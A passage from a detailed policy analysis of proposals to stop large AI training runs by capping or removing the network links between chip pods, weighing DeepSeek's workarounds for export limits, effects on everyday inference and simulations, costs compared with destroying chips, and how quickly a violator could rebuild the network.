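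Because a chip had to cross both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either figure, and it chose to slow the links. The A100's links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. Within about a month, Nvidia had announced the A800, which had the same computing performance but 400 GB/s links. The H800 followed in 2023, also with 400 GB/s links, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. So a chipmaker can release a version with slower links very quickly when it has a market to protect. But Nvidia slowed all of the chip's NVLink traffic, whereas Kulp and colleagues' fixed set would restrict only the traffic that leaves the pod.

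The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US blocked it, according to IFP. The new rule, issued in October 2023, dropped the link threshold and restricted chips based on their total processing performance and their performance per unit of area, which covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, instead had full-speed links and much less processing power. IFP describes it as slow for training but 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference.

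### How DeepSeek worked around the slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, released the model in December 2024, and later built R1 on it. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" explains how the engineers arranged the training to suit the hardware.

They did not use tensor parallelism during training because it depends most heavily on fast links inside the server. They divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Sending tokens to experts in other servers then took about as long as the computing itself, so chips that did these in sequence would have been idle roughly half the time.

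The engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which lets the chips compute on one batch of text while data for another is in transit. They also reduced the amount of data by limiting each token to experts in at most four servers and sending it to each server only once. Tokens travelled between servers over InfiniBand at about 50 GB/s, and the receiving chip passed them to its neighbours over NVLink, which delivered about 160 GB/s in practice. Managing this traffic occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip, or about 15 percent.

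With these changes, DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months. Working around the slower links took some processing power and a good deal of skilled engineering, but the restriction on links did not prevent a large training run or keep DeepSeek from building a leading model. IFP still thinks Chinese companies would have moved faster with unrestricted access to the best American chips, which is plausible.

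### Why removal is a different kind of restriction

This is weak evidence against plans that rely on cutting links, because the US had restricted a different part of the network, and only mildly. Inside the server, the H800's links ran at a little under half the speed of the H100's. Between servers, DeepSeek had a full-speed network, with a 400-gigabit InfiniBand connection for every chip, as in a typical H100 cluster. Proposals to remove the cluster network would cut the links between servers and leave those inside the server alone.

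The proposed cuts are also much larger. The network cards of 128 such chips can send 6,400 GB/s in total. Replacing them with one of Clymer's 100 MB/s copper connections would reduce that by a factor of 64,000, and Scher and Thiergart's cap would reduce it by a factor of about 50 million.

DeepSeek's approach worked because communication took about as long as computing, so the engineers could overlap the two. For most of the run, a training step took about 20 seconds. If each pod of 128 chips had held a full copy of V3 and exchanged gradients at 1 Mb/s, one exchange would have taken 124 days, far too long to overlap with a 20-second step. Even with the hundredfold reduction in communication from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, each step would have required more than a day of transfers.

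A developer in that position would have to change the training method so that the pods exchanged thousands of times less data. Researchers are already working on such methods, and DeepSeek's record suggests that treaty drafters should expect capable engineers to use whatever a limit still allows. A cap that slows today's best method by a factor of two or three is likely to fail as the 2022 threshold did. Scher and Thiergart's wide margin therefore looks sensible, though it inconveniences honest operators, and Lucid's cap looks risky for any model that fits in a rack.

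The Chinese case also included a limit on cluster size, which worked poorly. US rules forbid the export of certain chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", defined by the computing power in a given space. IFP calculated in 2025 that a site could hold only about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million, so they would have needed some 500 separate data centers to comply. IFP thought it likely that both Tencent and DeepSeek had already broken the rule, DeepSeek with the cluster that trained V3.

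IFP had to infer this from the size of the orders and what the companies had published about their models, because the US had no effective way to track the chips after export. Shortly after IFP made its case, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the H20 exports broke the supercomputer rule. IFP estimated that about a million H20s were already in China by then.

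## How much everyday AI use would survive?

Nearly all text-based use could continue if each pod were a 72-chip rack or about 128 older chips, as long as the cap lets the text through. Smaller pods would make fast replies from large models much more expensive. Companies would also have to redesign services that generate video or keep long conversations in shared storage. Also removing power and cooling, as the harsher version does, would put everyday use at far greater risk because the chips would need somewhere else to run.

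### How companies serve large models

DeepSeek runs its service in the usual way. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on one of its current models, describes 40 layers with 552 billion main weights. Each layer has 384 specialised experts and uses six of them for each token. According to *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), operators commonly divide the experts among the chips, while each chip tracks its own users' conversations.

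DeepSeek runs prompt reading and reply writing separately, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described, and has since added a third stage that converts images into a form the language model can use. Reading needs a lot of computing power, while writing needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results of every active conversation, so operators often choose different chips for each. In October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software behind its service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

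Sending tokens to their experts and back needs the fastest links. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculated how much those links limit reply speed. They assumed each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each one to nine experts. That makes about 6 MB of traffic per layer, which takes 121 microseconds over a 50 GB/s network card. Two batches take turns and the model has 61 layers, so each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB/s links inside a 72-chip rack, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200. At 1 Mb/s, the exchange would take more than an hour and a half per token, even if every chip had the whole allowance to itself.

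Other traffic often crosses racks too. vLLM (2026), a project that develops widely used software for running models, describes a shared store of context that extends to disks and ordinary servers and lets any group of chips resume any conversation. Newer hardware may also need links between racks. NVIDIA pairs its Vera Rubin racks with separate Groq accelerators that hold the experts, and *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could ideally make generation up to 2.48 times as productive as the best conventional layout on a GB200 rack. If the accelerators sit in a rack of their own, inspectors would have to treat both racks as one pod or accept the lost productivity.

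### What smaller pods cost

Fu and colleagues measured text generation on a GB200 rack with three open models of 229 to 397 billion weights. They first ran each copy of a model on one four-chip server, then spread its experts over 8, 16, 32 and 64 chips. Output per chip rose by 22 to 114 percent at its peak, which always came at 16 or 32 chips. Confining these models to four chips would therefore reduce their output by 18 to 53 percent from that peak, while confining them to one rack would not reduce it. The tests did not cover prompt reading, and the largest models in use are several times bigger than those tested.

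The loss for eight-chip servers depends on how quickly users want replies. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 on a 72-chip rack and on networked B200 servers.

| Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens, 72-chip rack | Cost per million tokens, 8-chip servers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| 75 | $0.07 | $0.08 |
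| 125 | $0.15 | $0.58 |
| 200 | $1.42 | $1.63 |
| 250 | $3.30 | $2.81 |

Twenty-five tokens per second is faster than most people read, so an ordinary chatbot would lose almost nothing. A programming assistant that writes 125 tokens per second would cost nearly four times as much. At the highest speeds, however, the servers are cheaper than the racks, probably because each chip handles few requests at once and fixed delays matter more than the speed of the links. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* shows the same reversal for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At 200 tokens per second, the model costs $1.41 per million tokens on servers with B300 chips and $2.10 on GB300 racks.

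DeepSeek-R1 is a fairly small model by 2026 standards, and a larger model can lose performance at lower reply speeds too. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that when DeepSeek released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, a GB200 rack performed up to five times better than B200 servers at modest reply speeds. The software for both was new and improved quickly, so the lasting gap may be smaller.

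A 128-chip pod of older hardware is slightly too small for the layout DeepSeek was using in 2025. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes groups of 32 chips for reading prompts and 144 for writing replies, so the writing group alone would not fit. But LMSYS ran both stages on 96 H100s, and each chip in the reading stage handled about 6,500 tokens per second, compared with 4,026 new tokens per second for each of DeepSeek's own chips. This suggests that DeepSeek could fit its service into 128 chips without a large loss. It does not prove that the smaller layout is better, because LMSYS used short prompts of about 2,000 tokens, which probably helped.

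Newer chips need even smaller groups. In a February 2026 test, vLLM (2026) used eight GB200s to process prompts for DeepSeek's models and eight more to generate the replies, at 10,100 tokens per second per chip. A 72-chip rack has room for four of these 16-chip groups.

Some of the best published results may still depend on links between racks. Shan and colleagues had two GB300 racks, and in their later tests, up to twelve groups of chips read prompts and fed one group of 16 chips that wrote the responses. If each reading group had more than four chips, the twelve-group layout would not fit in a single rack. An operator limited to one rack would also find it harder to shift chips between reading and writing as demand changed.

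### Which models would no longer fit?

Confining each model to one server would exclude some of the largest models. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 TB even at half a byte per weight. An eight-chip H100 server has only 0.64 TB of fast memory. vLLM's developers consider K3 too large for a conventional single server and ran it on sixteen GB300s. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 0.8 TB at the same precision, which is also too much for an H100 server, but it fits on a server of eight H20s with 141 GB each.

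All of these models would fit in a 72-chip rack, which has 13.5 TB of memory. Lucid Computing estimates that the largest model in use has 6 trillion weights, which would fill less than half of that memory at one byte per weight. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10.2 TB, so it could also hold a model of that size, but with less room for users' conversations.

### Long contexts

Long documents and conversations fill the memory that the model's weights leave free. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compared one H20 server with two sharing the model. The single server was faster for one user, generating 183 to 271 tokens per second, compared with 150 to 174 for the pair. But with a million tokens of context, the single server had room for only one request at a time, while the pair could handle four.

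Larger groups also process long prompts faster. Four H20 servers processed a million tokens in 43.7 seconds, while two would have taken about 79. All of these layouts fit easily in a 128-chip pod. GB300 racks can also handle long prompts, reaching 226 tokens per second per chip on 128,000-token prompts in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026).

Shared storage would be a bigger problem. 叶 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* that requests to DeepSeek on Huawei chips average 98,000 tokens and typically get the first word back in 277 milliseconds. The table shows how long it would take to move the stored context for one such request into a pod under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mb/s and Lucid's cap of 1,000 Mb/s. The context sizes come from Zhao and colleagues and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

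| Model | Stored context per token | Total for 98,000 tokens | Time at 1 Mb/s | Time at 1,000 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 51 GB | 4.7 days | 6.7 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 6.9 GB | 15 hours | 55 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 87 MB | 12 minutes | 0.7 seconds |

Even Lucid's generous cap would let a rack fetch only one or two of these contexts per second for the newest model. The text itself would take less than two seconds to send at 1 Mb/s, so resending it and having the chips reread it would be quicker. But rereading wastes computing, which DeepSeek avoids by keeping stored context for at least 72 hours.

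Operators could instead keep the storage inside each pod and send returning users to the pod they used before. This has become much easier because newer models store less. One terabyte of disk can hold V4.1-Flash's context for about 11,000 requests of average length. A busy pod could not pass a conversation to an idle one unless the idle pod reprocessed it, but most users would probably notice little difference.

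### Images and video

Image input would also work best with every stage in the same pod. V4.1-Flash turns its largest images, about 1,344 pixels on each side, into 1,024 tokens of 5,120 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that is about 10 MB, many times the size of a typical compressed photograph. The operator should therefore send the photograph into the pod and convert it there.

Video generation is harder to fit under a tight cap. It used little bandwidth on Sarbakysh and Moskvin's old chips, but faster chips will finish clips sooner and so need more bandwidth to send them to users. Ordinary streaming video takes a few megabits per second, so a whole pod capped at 1 Mb/s could not supply even one viewer continuously, while a pod capped at 1,000 Mb/s could supply several hundred. Under a tight cap, video would need its own allowance, as images would, and inspectors would have to make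 sure that nobody used the allowance to send gradients.

### Large teams of agents

AI agents work through a task in many steps, using tools and sometimes starting other agents for parts of it. vLLM examined records of real programming sessions collected by SemiAnalysis. The median session had 43 turns, and the median request contained 142,000 tokens but produced only 444. In 44 percent of sessions, the main agent started at least one other agent.

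Agents exchange text, so a team of them can be spread over many pods. Twelve GB300s ran 256 agent sessions at once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which works out to about 1,500 for a full rack. Kimi K3 needed 16 chips for 48 sessions, so a rack could run about 190, and a thousand sessions would take six racks.

Resending context is a bigger problem than the messages between agents. Agents usually send the whole history back to the model at every turn, although the chips have already processed more than 96 percent of it. At the rate vLLM measured for V4-Pro, a rack would receive roughly 100 Mb/s of text, far more than the chatbot figures on which the proposed caps are based. If the operator kept the history inside the pod and sent only new text, the traffic would fall to about 4 Mb/s.

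Helpers often start from a copy of the main agent's context. If the operator placed a helper in another pod, the chips there would have to process that context again. Two H20 servers at their best measured rate would need about eight seconds to process 142,000 tokens. That delay is tolerable in an hour-long task, but the delays would add up if agents started helpers constantly.

### Moving a gigawatt of chips to small sites

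Suppose an agreement closes a one-gigawatt site and lets the owner move the chips to sites of 5 to 20 megawatts. Shan and colleagues estimate that a B200 needs about 2.17 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so one gigawatt supports about 460,000 of them. If chips in 72-chip racks need the same amount each, one rack needs about 156 kilowatts.

| Size of each site | Sites needed | Chips per site | 72-chip racks per site |
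|---|---|---|---|
| 5 megawatts | 200 | 2,300 | 32 |
| 10 megawatts | 100 | 4,600 | 64 |
| 20 megawatts | 50 | 9,200 | 128 |

Even the smallest of these sites could serve any of the models above, since no model needs more than a few racks. Small sites would be no worse at inference than the original one, but the limits on links would have to apply to them too.

Cooling is harder. GB200 and GB300 racks are liquid-cooled and need pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. A 5-megawatt site can have all of this, and 32 racks are a fairly modest installation. But older server rooms typically have enough air cooling for about 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack, a tenth or less of what a GB200 or GB300 rack needs. Suppliers sell units that cool the liquid with room air, but the building must still remove the same amount of heat. The floor would also have to support racks that weigh more than a tonne each.

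Eight-chip B200 servers would be easier to move because they come in air-cooled versions. Each server needs about 17 kilowatts, so an older room might hold one per rack, with plenty of empty space. But these servers also lose the most when operators cut the links between them, and the hardware that would lose the least is the hardest to move.

Spare capacity is the least certain part of the example. The published proposals do not cover moving chips to smaller sites, so they include no count of suitable vacant space. If 5 percent of the capacity at small sites were empty, absorbing one gigawatt of chips would take 20 gigawatts of such sites, and much of the empty space would lack liquid cooling. Data-center space has been scarce during the AI building boom, so there may not be enough.

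Any shortage of suitable space would reduce everyday use. By June 2026, B200 servers running DeepSeek-V4-Pro could process nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, at 50 tokens per second for each user. At that rate, one gigawatt handles about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 40 percent of Google's total for May 2026. If the owner could find only 200 megawatts of suitable space, four-fifths of that service would stop until someone built more. Governments could reduce the disruption by having owners prepare the new sites first and move the chips in stages, but the large site could still be used for training in the meantime.

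### Weather forecasts and other simulations

Scientists use many of the same chips and networks to simulate weather, fluids, materials and particle physics. A tight cap would probably stop the larger simulations, because the parts of a simulation, unlike separate copies of an AI model, depend on each other at every step.

A weather model divides the atmosphere into columns of air and calculates how each affects its neighbours. Suppose one pod handles a square of 1,000 by 1,000 columns, with 100 levels and ten four-byte quantities at each level. At every step, the pod has to send the values along its edges, which total 16 MB, to neighbouring pods. At 1 Mb/s, each exchange takes more than two minutes. A ten-day forecast has 2,880 five-minute steps, so the exchanges alone would take over four days, and nearly half the forecast would be out of date before it was finished. At 1,000 Mb/s, all the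 exchanges together would take about six minutes.

Real models often exchange data several times per step, and some need every part of the simulation to communicate with every other part, which would make them even slower. Simulations that fit inside a pod would survive, including many studies of single proteins. Trained AI weather models would also survive because they often run on one chip, although they usually rely on conventional weather models for training data and starting conditions. Many weather services still use ordinary processors, which an agreement on AI chips could leave unrestricted.

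Governments would probably demand exemptions for their own machines. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and the United States is unlikely to disconnect it at another country's request. But an exempt machine with thousands of AI-capable chips and a full-speed network could also train models. Inspectors would need another way to check what it was doing, and governments are especially reluctant to let foreigners examine secret weapons work.

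## Is it cheaper than destroying the chips?

Removing the network is cheaper than destroying the chips, by roughly a factor of ten in equipment costs. At a site full of Nvidia's newest racks, the network that a crew could remove accounts for about 5 percent of the site's cost, while the chips and their memory account for about 42 percent. The small loss makes the measure easier to accept, but a government that broke the agreement would also need to spend little to replace the network.

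### What a large site costs

Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated in October 2026 that a one-gigawatt site of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks would cost $39.5 billion, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). The site has 3,557 racks, each of which holds 72 chips and costs $7.52 million. The first four rows below are Bernstein's prices for the parts of a rack, multiplied by 3,557.

| Part of the site | Cost per gigawatt | Share |
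|---|---|---|
| AI chips and their attached memory | $16.6 billion | 42% |
| Other rack hardware, such as ordinary processors and storage | $6.0 billion | 15% |
| Links inside racks | $2.1 billion | 5% |
| Links between racks, including the front end | $2.1 billion | 5% |
| Power equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion | 5% |
| Other electrical and mechanical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
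| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion | 11% |

Other estimates of the total differ, partly because people count a gigawatt differently. Bernstein counts all the power a site uses, while Epoch AI counts only the power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's overview *The finances of AI* gives a May 2026 estimate of $38 billion. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), was $44 billion, or closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates $41 billion in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026).

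Suppliers give higher figures. Nvidia told investors that a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 to $60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, put a Vera Rubin site at $47 billion per gigawatt and each rack at $9.1 million, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Liu's rack price matches the one Bernstein used before its October cut, and both estimates use 3,557 racks, so they are probably not independent.

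The sources agree more closely on the cost of networking. A Columbia Business School slide deck estimates it at 15 percent of the cost of computing equipment, or $4.2 billion per gigawatt, which matches the total of the table's two network rows. Bernstein's 2025 estimate for the older GB200 racks was 13 percent of the cost of the whole site. But about half of the Vera Rubin figure is for links inside the rack, which the proposals would leave in place.

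The harsher version of the measure would put more equipment out of use. Power and cooling together cost $5 billion per gigawatt, more than twice as much as the links between racks. The purchase price of the removed equipment understates the harm. In Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt example, substations, high-voltage lines and the grid connection account for only $0.4 billion of the $8.2 billion total, but removing them would idle everything else on the site. Bernstein calculates that a Vera Rubin site loses $6.6 billion a year in value if the owner spreads its cost over six years, and that loss continues even when the chips are idle.

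### A worked example with 100,000 chips

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, provide a simple way to get from the price of a chip to the price of a cluster. They multiply by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. For 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, the steps are:

- Chips: 100,000 × $25,000 = $2.5 billion
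- Complete servers: $2.5 billion × 1.64 = $4.1 billion
- Complete cluster: $4.1 billion × 1.23 = $5.0 billion

The last step adds about $0.9 billion, all for networking. Cottier and colleagues started from an estimate that the network made up 19 percent of the cost of Nvidia's reference design for H100 clusters, which gives a multiplier of 1.23 (100 divided by the remaining 81). The 1.64, an average from three older generations of Nvidia servers, already includes the fast links inside each server. For clusters of more than about 4,000 chips, the same estimate rises to 20 percent because the network needs a third layer of switches. That would bring the network in this example to just over $1 billion.

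The server total is consistent with Patel and Nishball's 2024 figure of more than $4 billion for servers in a 100,000-chip cluster. Prices have changed since then. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) put an H100 server at $190,000, or $250,000 with networking, storage and other items. They put a GB200 rack at $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with the same additions. The table applies these prices, and Bernstein's for Vera Rubin, to 100,000 chips.

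| System | All computing hardware | Network outside the server or rack |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 chips, with the 2024 multipliers | $5.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| H100 servers, 2025 prices | $3.1 billion | Under $0.75 billion |
| GB200 racks, 2025 prices | $5.4 billion | Under $1.1 billion |
| Vera Rubin racks, 2026 prices | $10.4 billion | $0.8 billion |

The middle rows give upper limits because the extra cost also covers storage and other items. For Vera Rubin, the removable network is about 8 percent of the hardware cost. At the old share of 19 percent, it would have cost about $2.0 billion. The share fell because chips have become much more expensive and links inside the rack now do work that once needed the outer network. As hardware improves, removing the outer network sacrifices a smaller share of the investment.

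The loss also depends on which hardware a company bought. AMD's rack has up to three network cards per chip, and Bernstein puts its total networking cost at $1.47 million, compared with $1.17 million for Vera Rubin. OpenAI's Jalapeno system, designed for inference, relies less on links between systems, so its owner would lose less. Google uses optical switches to join its 64-chip systems into much larger groups, and inspectors would have to remove part of that fast network too. Google's networking costs about $5.3 billion per gigawatt, though that includes some networking inside the 64-chip systems. Companies would probably argue hard over where to draw the boundary of a pod.

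### Four ways to stop large training runs

This comparison uses the Vera Rubin example with 100,000 chips. The labor figures and the price of the bandwidth limiters are rough assumptions, since nobody seems to have published actual figures.

| Measure | Equipment lost | Income lost | Labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap bandwidth | None, but limiters might cost $70 million | Large training runs and some serving efficiency | Installation, then inspections for as long as the cap lasts |
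| Remove and store the network | None at first, though it loses value in storage | As with a cap | About $8 million, plus guarded storage |
| Destroy the network | $0.8 billion | As with a cap, and a longer wait after a permitted restart | Perhaps slightly less than careful removal |
| Destroy the chips | $6.5 billion to $10.4 billion | Everything the site earns, probably over $3 billion a year | About $10 million |

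The $70 million for a cap assumes $50,000 per rack. Removing a full-speed network with three layers of switches would mean unplugging about three links per chip, or 300,000 in all. If a technician paid $100 an hour needs 15 minutes to unplug, label and pack each link, labor would cost $7.5 million. Patel and Nishball warn that cabling is slow work because the two ends of a link can be 50 metres apart. Even if the job took five times as long, it would cost less than 5 percent of what the network did. Destroying the chips at an hour apiece would cost $10 million, which is also trivial compared with their value. Labor cost is therefore a poor reason to prefer one option over another.

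The lower figure for destroying chips covers only the chips and their memory, and the higher one covers whole racks. The loss would probably be nearer the higher figure, because the rest of a rack has few uses without the chips. The owner would also have about $5 billion of buildings, power and cooling equipment sitting unused.

To estimate income, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, provide a useful floor. They put the full cost of owning a Vera Rubin chip at $3.57 an hour, so 100,000 of them must earn $3.1 billion a year just to break even. Owners usually hope for much more. SemiAnalysis lists the older GB200 at $1.86 an hour to own and $4.00 to rent. If customers rented 100,000 of those all year, they would bring in $3.5 billion against costs of $1.6 billion. (This income should not simply be added to the price of the destroyed chips, since the chips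 are valuable mainly because of what they can earn.)

Cutting the links would preserve most of this income only if enough customers wanted inference. Companies that had been training models would have many spare chips, and rental prices might fall. If the owner of the 100,000 chips lost a tenth of the break-even income for three years, the loss would exceed the price of the removed network.

### What the surviving chips are worth

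The surviving chips could keep serving users, though some services would lose efficiency. Ibarra and colleagues report that the cloud company CoreWeave tested a pre-production Vera Rubin rack with no network outside it, and that it served DeepSeek-R1 faster than a GB200 rack.

Keeping the chips would also make a permitted restart much cheaper. An owner who still had them would need at most $0.8 billion of new networking, compared with $10.4 billion for a new set of racks. This saving would shrink over time. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year as better products appear. At that rate, $10.4 billion of racks would be worth about $4 billion after three years and $2 billion after five. If the agreement also slowed the development of new chips, the old ones would hold their value longer.

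Stored network equipment also loses value, which weakens the case for storing it instead of destroying it. After five years, $0.8 billion of equipment might be worth $160 million. Storage saves money and allows a quick restart if the pause is short, but under an agreement meant to last a decade, destroying the network costs little more and removes a ready-made set of parts that a government could seize.

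Keeping the chips also helps if someone cheats. If one country hid a cluster while the others destroyed theirs, the honest countries would have no quick way to catch up. Countries that had only disconnected their chips could rebuild their clusters, and that threat might discourage cheating.

### What a violator would keep

The low price is also the measure's main weakness, because the cost of replacing the network would not deter a government that wanted to restart training. Without its network, a site with 100,000 Vera Rubin chips still has about 92 percent of its computing hardware by value. The missing network costs $0.8 billion, about what Anthropic spent on computing in a week in the third quarter of 2026, judging by Epoch AI's figure of nearly $10 billion for the quarter.

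Destroying the chips would force a violator to spend many times as much as replacing the networks, power and cooling would, and to get new chips from a small number of suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on there being so few suppliers to track new chips. It would still keep existing chips running at monitored sites, where inspectors would check what they were used for. Scher and colleagues evidently think access to current AI is worth the extra risk and inspection.

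Whether the savings are worth it depends largely on how long a violator would take to rebuild. If a violator could replace the network in weeks, removing it instead of destroying the chips would save owners billions of dollars but do little to hold back a determined state. Destroying chips seems excessive for a one-year pause, but the case for it is stronger if governments expect an agreement to last and doubt that inspections will continue.

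### Who would pay?

The five largest American builders of data centers, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which is more than their operations bring in. They increasingly lease sites from developers and investment funds, which borrow from banks and private lenders. AI companies such as Anthropic rent much of their computing from the big technology companies.

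The contracts would determine how the loss is spread along this chain. If only the network is removed, a tenant probably still owes rent, because the building and chips still work. The tenant would then bear most of the cost, and an AI company that had planned to train its next model there might lose more than anyone. If power and cooling are removed too, tenants may refuse to pay for a site they cannot use. Developers could then struggle to repay their loans, and lenders would bear some of the loss. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements already make it hard to see who carries the risk.

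No one seems to have published a detailed plan for compensating companies whose networks an agreement disables. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement they propose would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They suggest attracting reluctant countries with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but those benefits would go to governments, which may not own the equipment.

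Buying out the removable equipment would cost far less than buying out the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of new capacity by 2032. At Bernstein's current prices, the removable networks for all that capacity would cost about $380 billion, and the chips and their memory about $3 trillion. Governments could also promise to return stored equipment, which would reduce the bill for a short pause.

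Paying for lost income would be harder, because companies would claim profits from models they never got to train. The US government must generally compensate owners for property it takes, but courts are much less willing to order payment when a rule only restricts how owners use it. A bandwidth cap might therefore leave companies with a weaker claim than physical removal, even if they lost the same income. Yearly payments that depend on passing inspections would be safer than a lump sum, which a company could spend on a new network.

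## How quickly could the network be rebuilt?

If the parts were in storage nearby, a large crew could probably reconnect 100,000 chips in one to two months and begin training on some of them after about three weeks. Getting new parts could add from a few days to more than a year, depending on who controls the factories. A violator could also skip most of the work by building a much smaller network from ordinary Ethernet equipment, which might slow training only modestly.

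### What a crew would have to put back

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks that OpenAI and Microsoft use for their largest training runs, and works through a design for 100,000 chips. Each chip's network card sends 800 Gb/s. A standard switch has 64 ports at that speed, and three layers of these switches can connect only 65,536 chips. A bigger cluster needs a fourth layer or slower links between its parts. The design instead splits each card's output into eight links of 100 Gb/s. The same switch then has 512 ports, and two layers can connect 131,072 chips.

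*Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) counts the switches and optics for both layouts at 65,536 cards. The table shows these counts scaled up to 100,000 cards.

| Part | Three layers of switches | Two layers, with split links |
|---|---|---|
| Network cards | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Switches | 7,800 | 4,700 |
| Full-speed links | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Optical transceivers | 600,000 | 400,000 |

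The three-layer figures are too low if every chip must be able to communicate with every other chip at full speed, since that would require the fourth layer. In the two-layer column, eight split links count as one because a single transceiver can carry several of them. Technicians would still have to route 1.6 million thin connections to the right switches, although they would lay them in bundles.

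Some operators need fewer optics. Patel and Nishball describe a layout with the leaf switch in the middle of each rack, close enough to the chips for copper cable. This removes the optics from a quarter to a third of the network, and the factory can test those links before shipping the rack. The network cards sit inside the servers, so the people who dismantle a network might well leave them there. A violator would then not have to obtain 100,000 cards or open every server to install them.

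### From loose parts to a stable run

The crew first mounts the switches, lays fibre between the racks, cleans the fibre ends and plugs them in. Engineers then load software and addresses onto the switches, check each cable against the wiring plan, and push full traffic through every link to find the bad ones. They repair faults and retest until a training run keeps going.

*From bare metal to a 70B model* describes the problems that the AI company Imbue and its partners had when they set up 4,088 H100s with 320 switches and more than 12,000 connections. At first the management software could not find the switches, because a design error in the top layer had split the network into eight separate ones. After technicians rewired it, nearly every port overheated because gaps between the switches let hot air flow back to the front. Then many links failed under load or kept cutting in and out.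 Once about 10 percent of the network had faults, automatic rerouting could no longer work around them. Imbue's engineers found the remaining bad links by sending as much data as they could through every port at once. Their slowest check, which they used on new machines and when they suspected stalls, could take 12 to 24 hours.

The whole project took a few months, including the training of a 70-billion-weight model. But much of the trouble was in the servers. About a tenth of them would not start, and about a quarter had internal cables that needed reseating. A site that had been serving users until the day of the violation would have working servers and the old wiring plan, so its engineers would have fewer problems to fix. They could also start training before the repairs were finished, as Imbue did on 100 to 200 machines.

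Newer software also lets training continue despite network faults. Patel and Nishball calculated in 2024 that a new 100,000-chip cluster would have its first link failure after about 26 minutes, even if each link lasted five years on average. OpenAI's system spreads each transfer over many paths, usually more than a hundred, and stops using a failed path within tens of microseconds. Araujo and colleagues started a run on 75,000 chips without telling the system which links were bad, and the losses became negligible within a couple of minutes. Operators had to reboot four switches between racks during the same run, and in the case the researchers describe, the reboot itself did not affect training. Another program probes every link each millisecond and shows which one is faulty, so technicians can repair links while the run continues.

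The run still stops if the transceiver at any chip's own network card fails. A crew would therefore have to get those 100,000 connections right, but could take less care with the layer above. The companies have published the specification for anyone to use, though it needs recent network cards.

By a rough estimate, the physical work would take 500 technicians 20 days for 200,000 links, or 30 days for 300,000. This assumes that each technician works ten hours a day and that each link takes half an hour of labor, including cleaning and a first test. If a tenth of the links then needed an hour of repair each, that would add four to six days. Twice as many technicians could in principle halve these times, as long as they didn't get in each other's way.

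The rebuild time depends largely on whether the fibre is left intact in its trays. If it is, and the agreement required removing only the switches and transceivers, the same crew might need just five minutes per transceiver, or seven to ten days in all. Removing or cutting the fibre would take little extra effort and add weeks to the rebuild.

### Colossus in Memphis

The fastest large build on record is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk wrote in early September that the 100,000-chip cluster was online and had taken 122 days "from start to finish". NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the network, gave the same figure and said training began 19 days after the first rack reached the data center floor.

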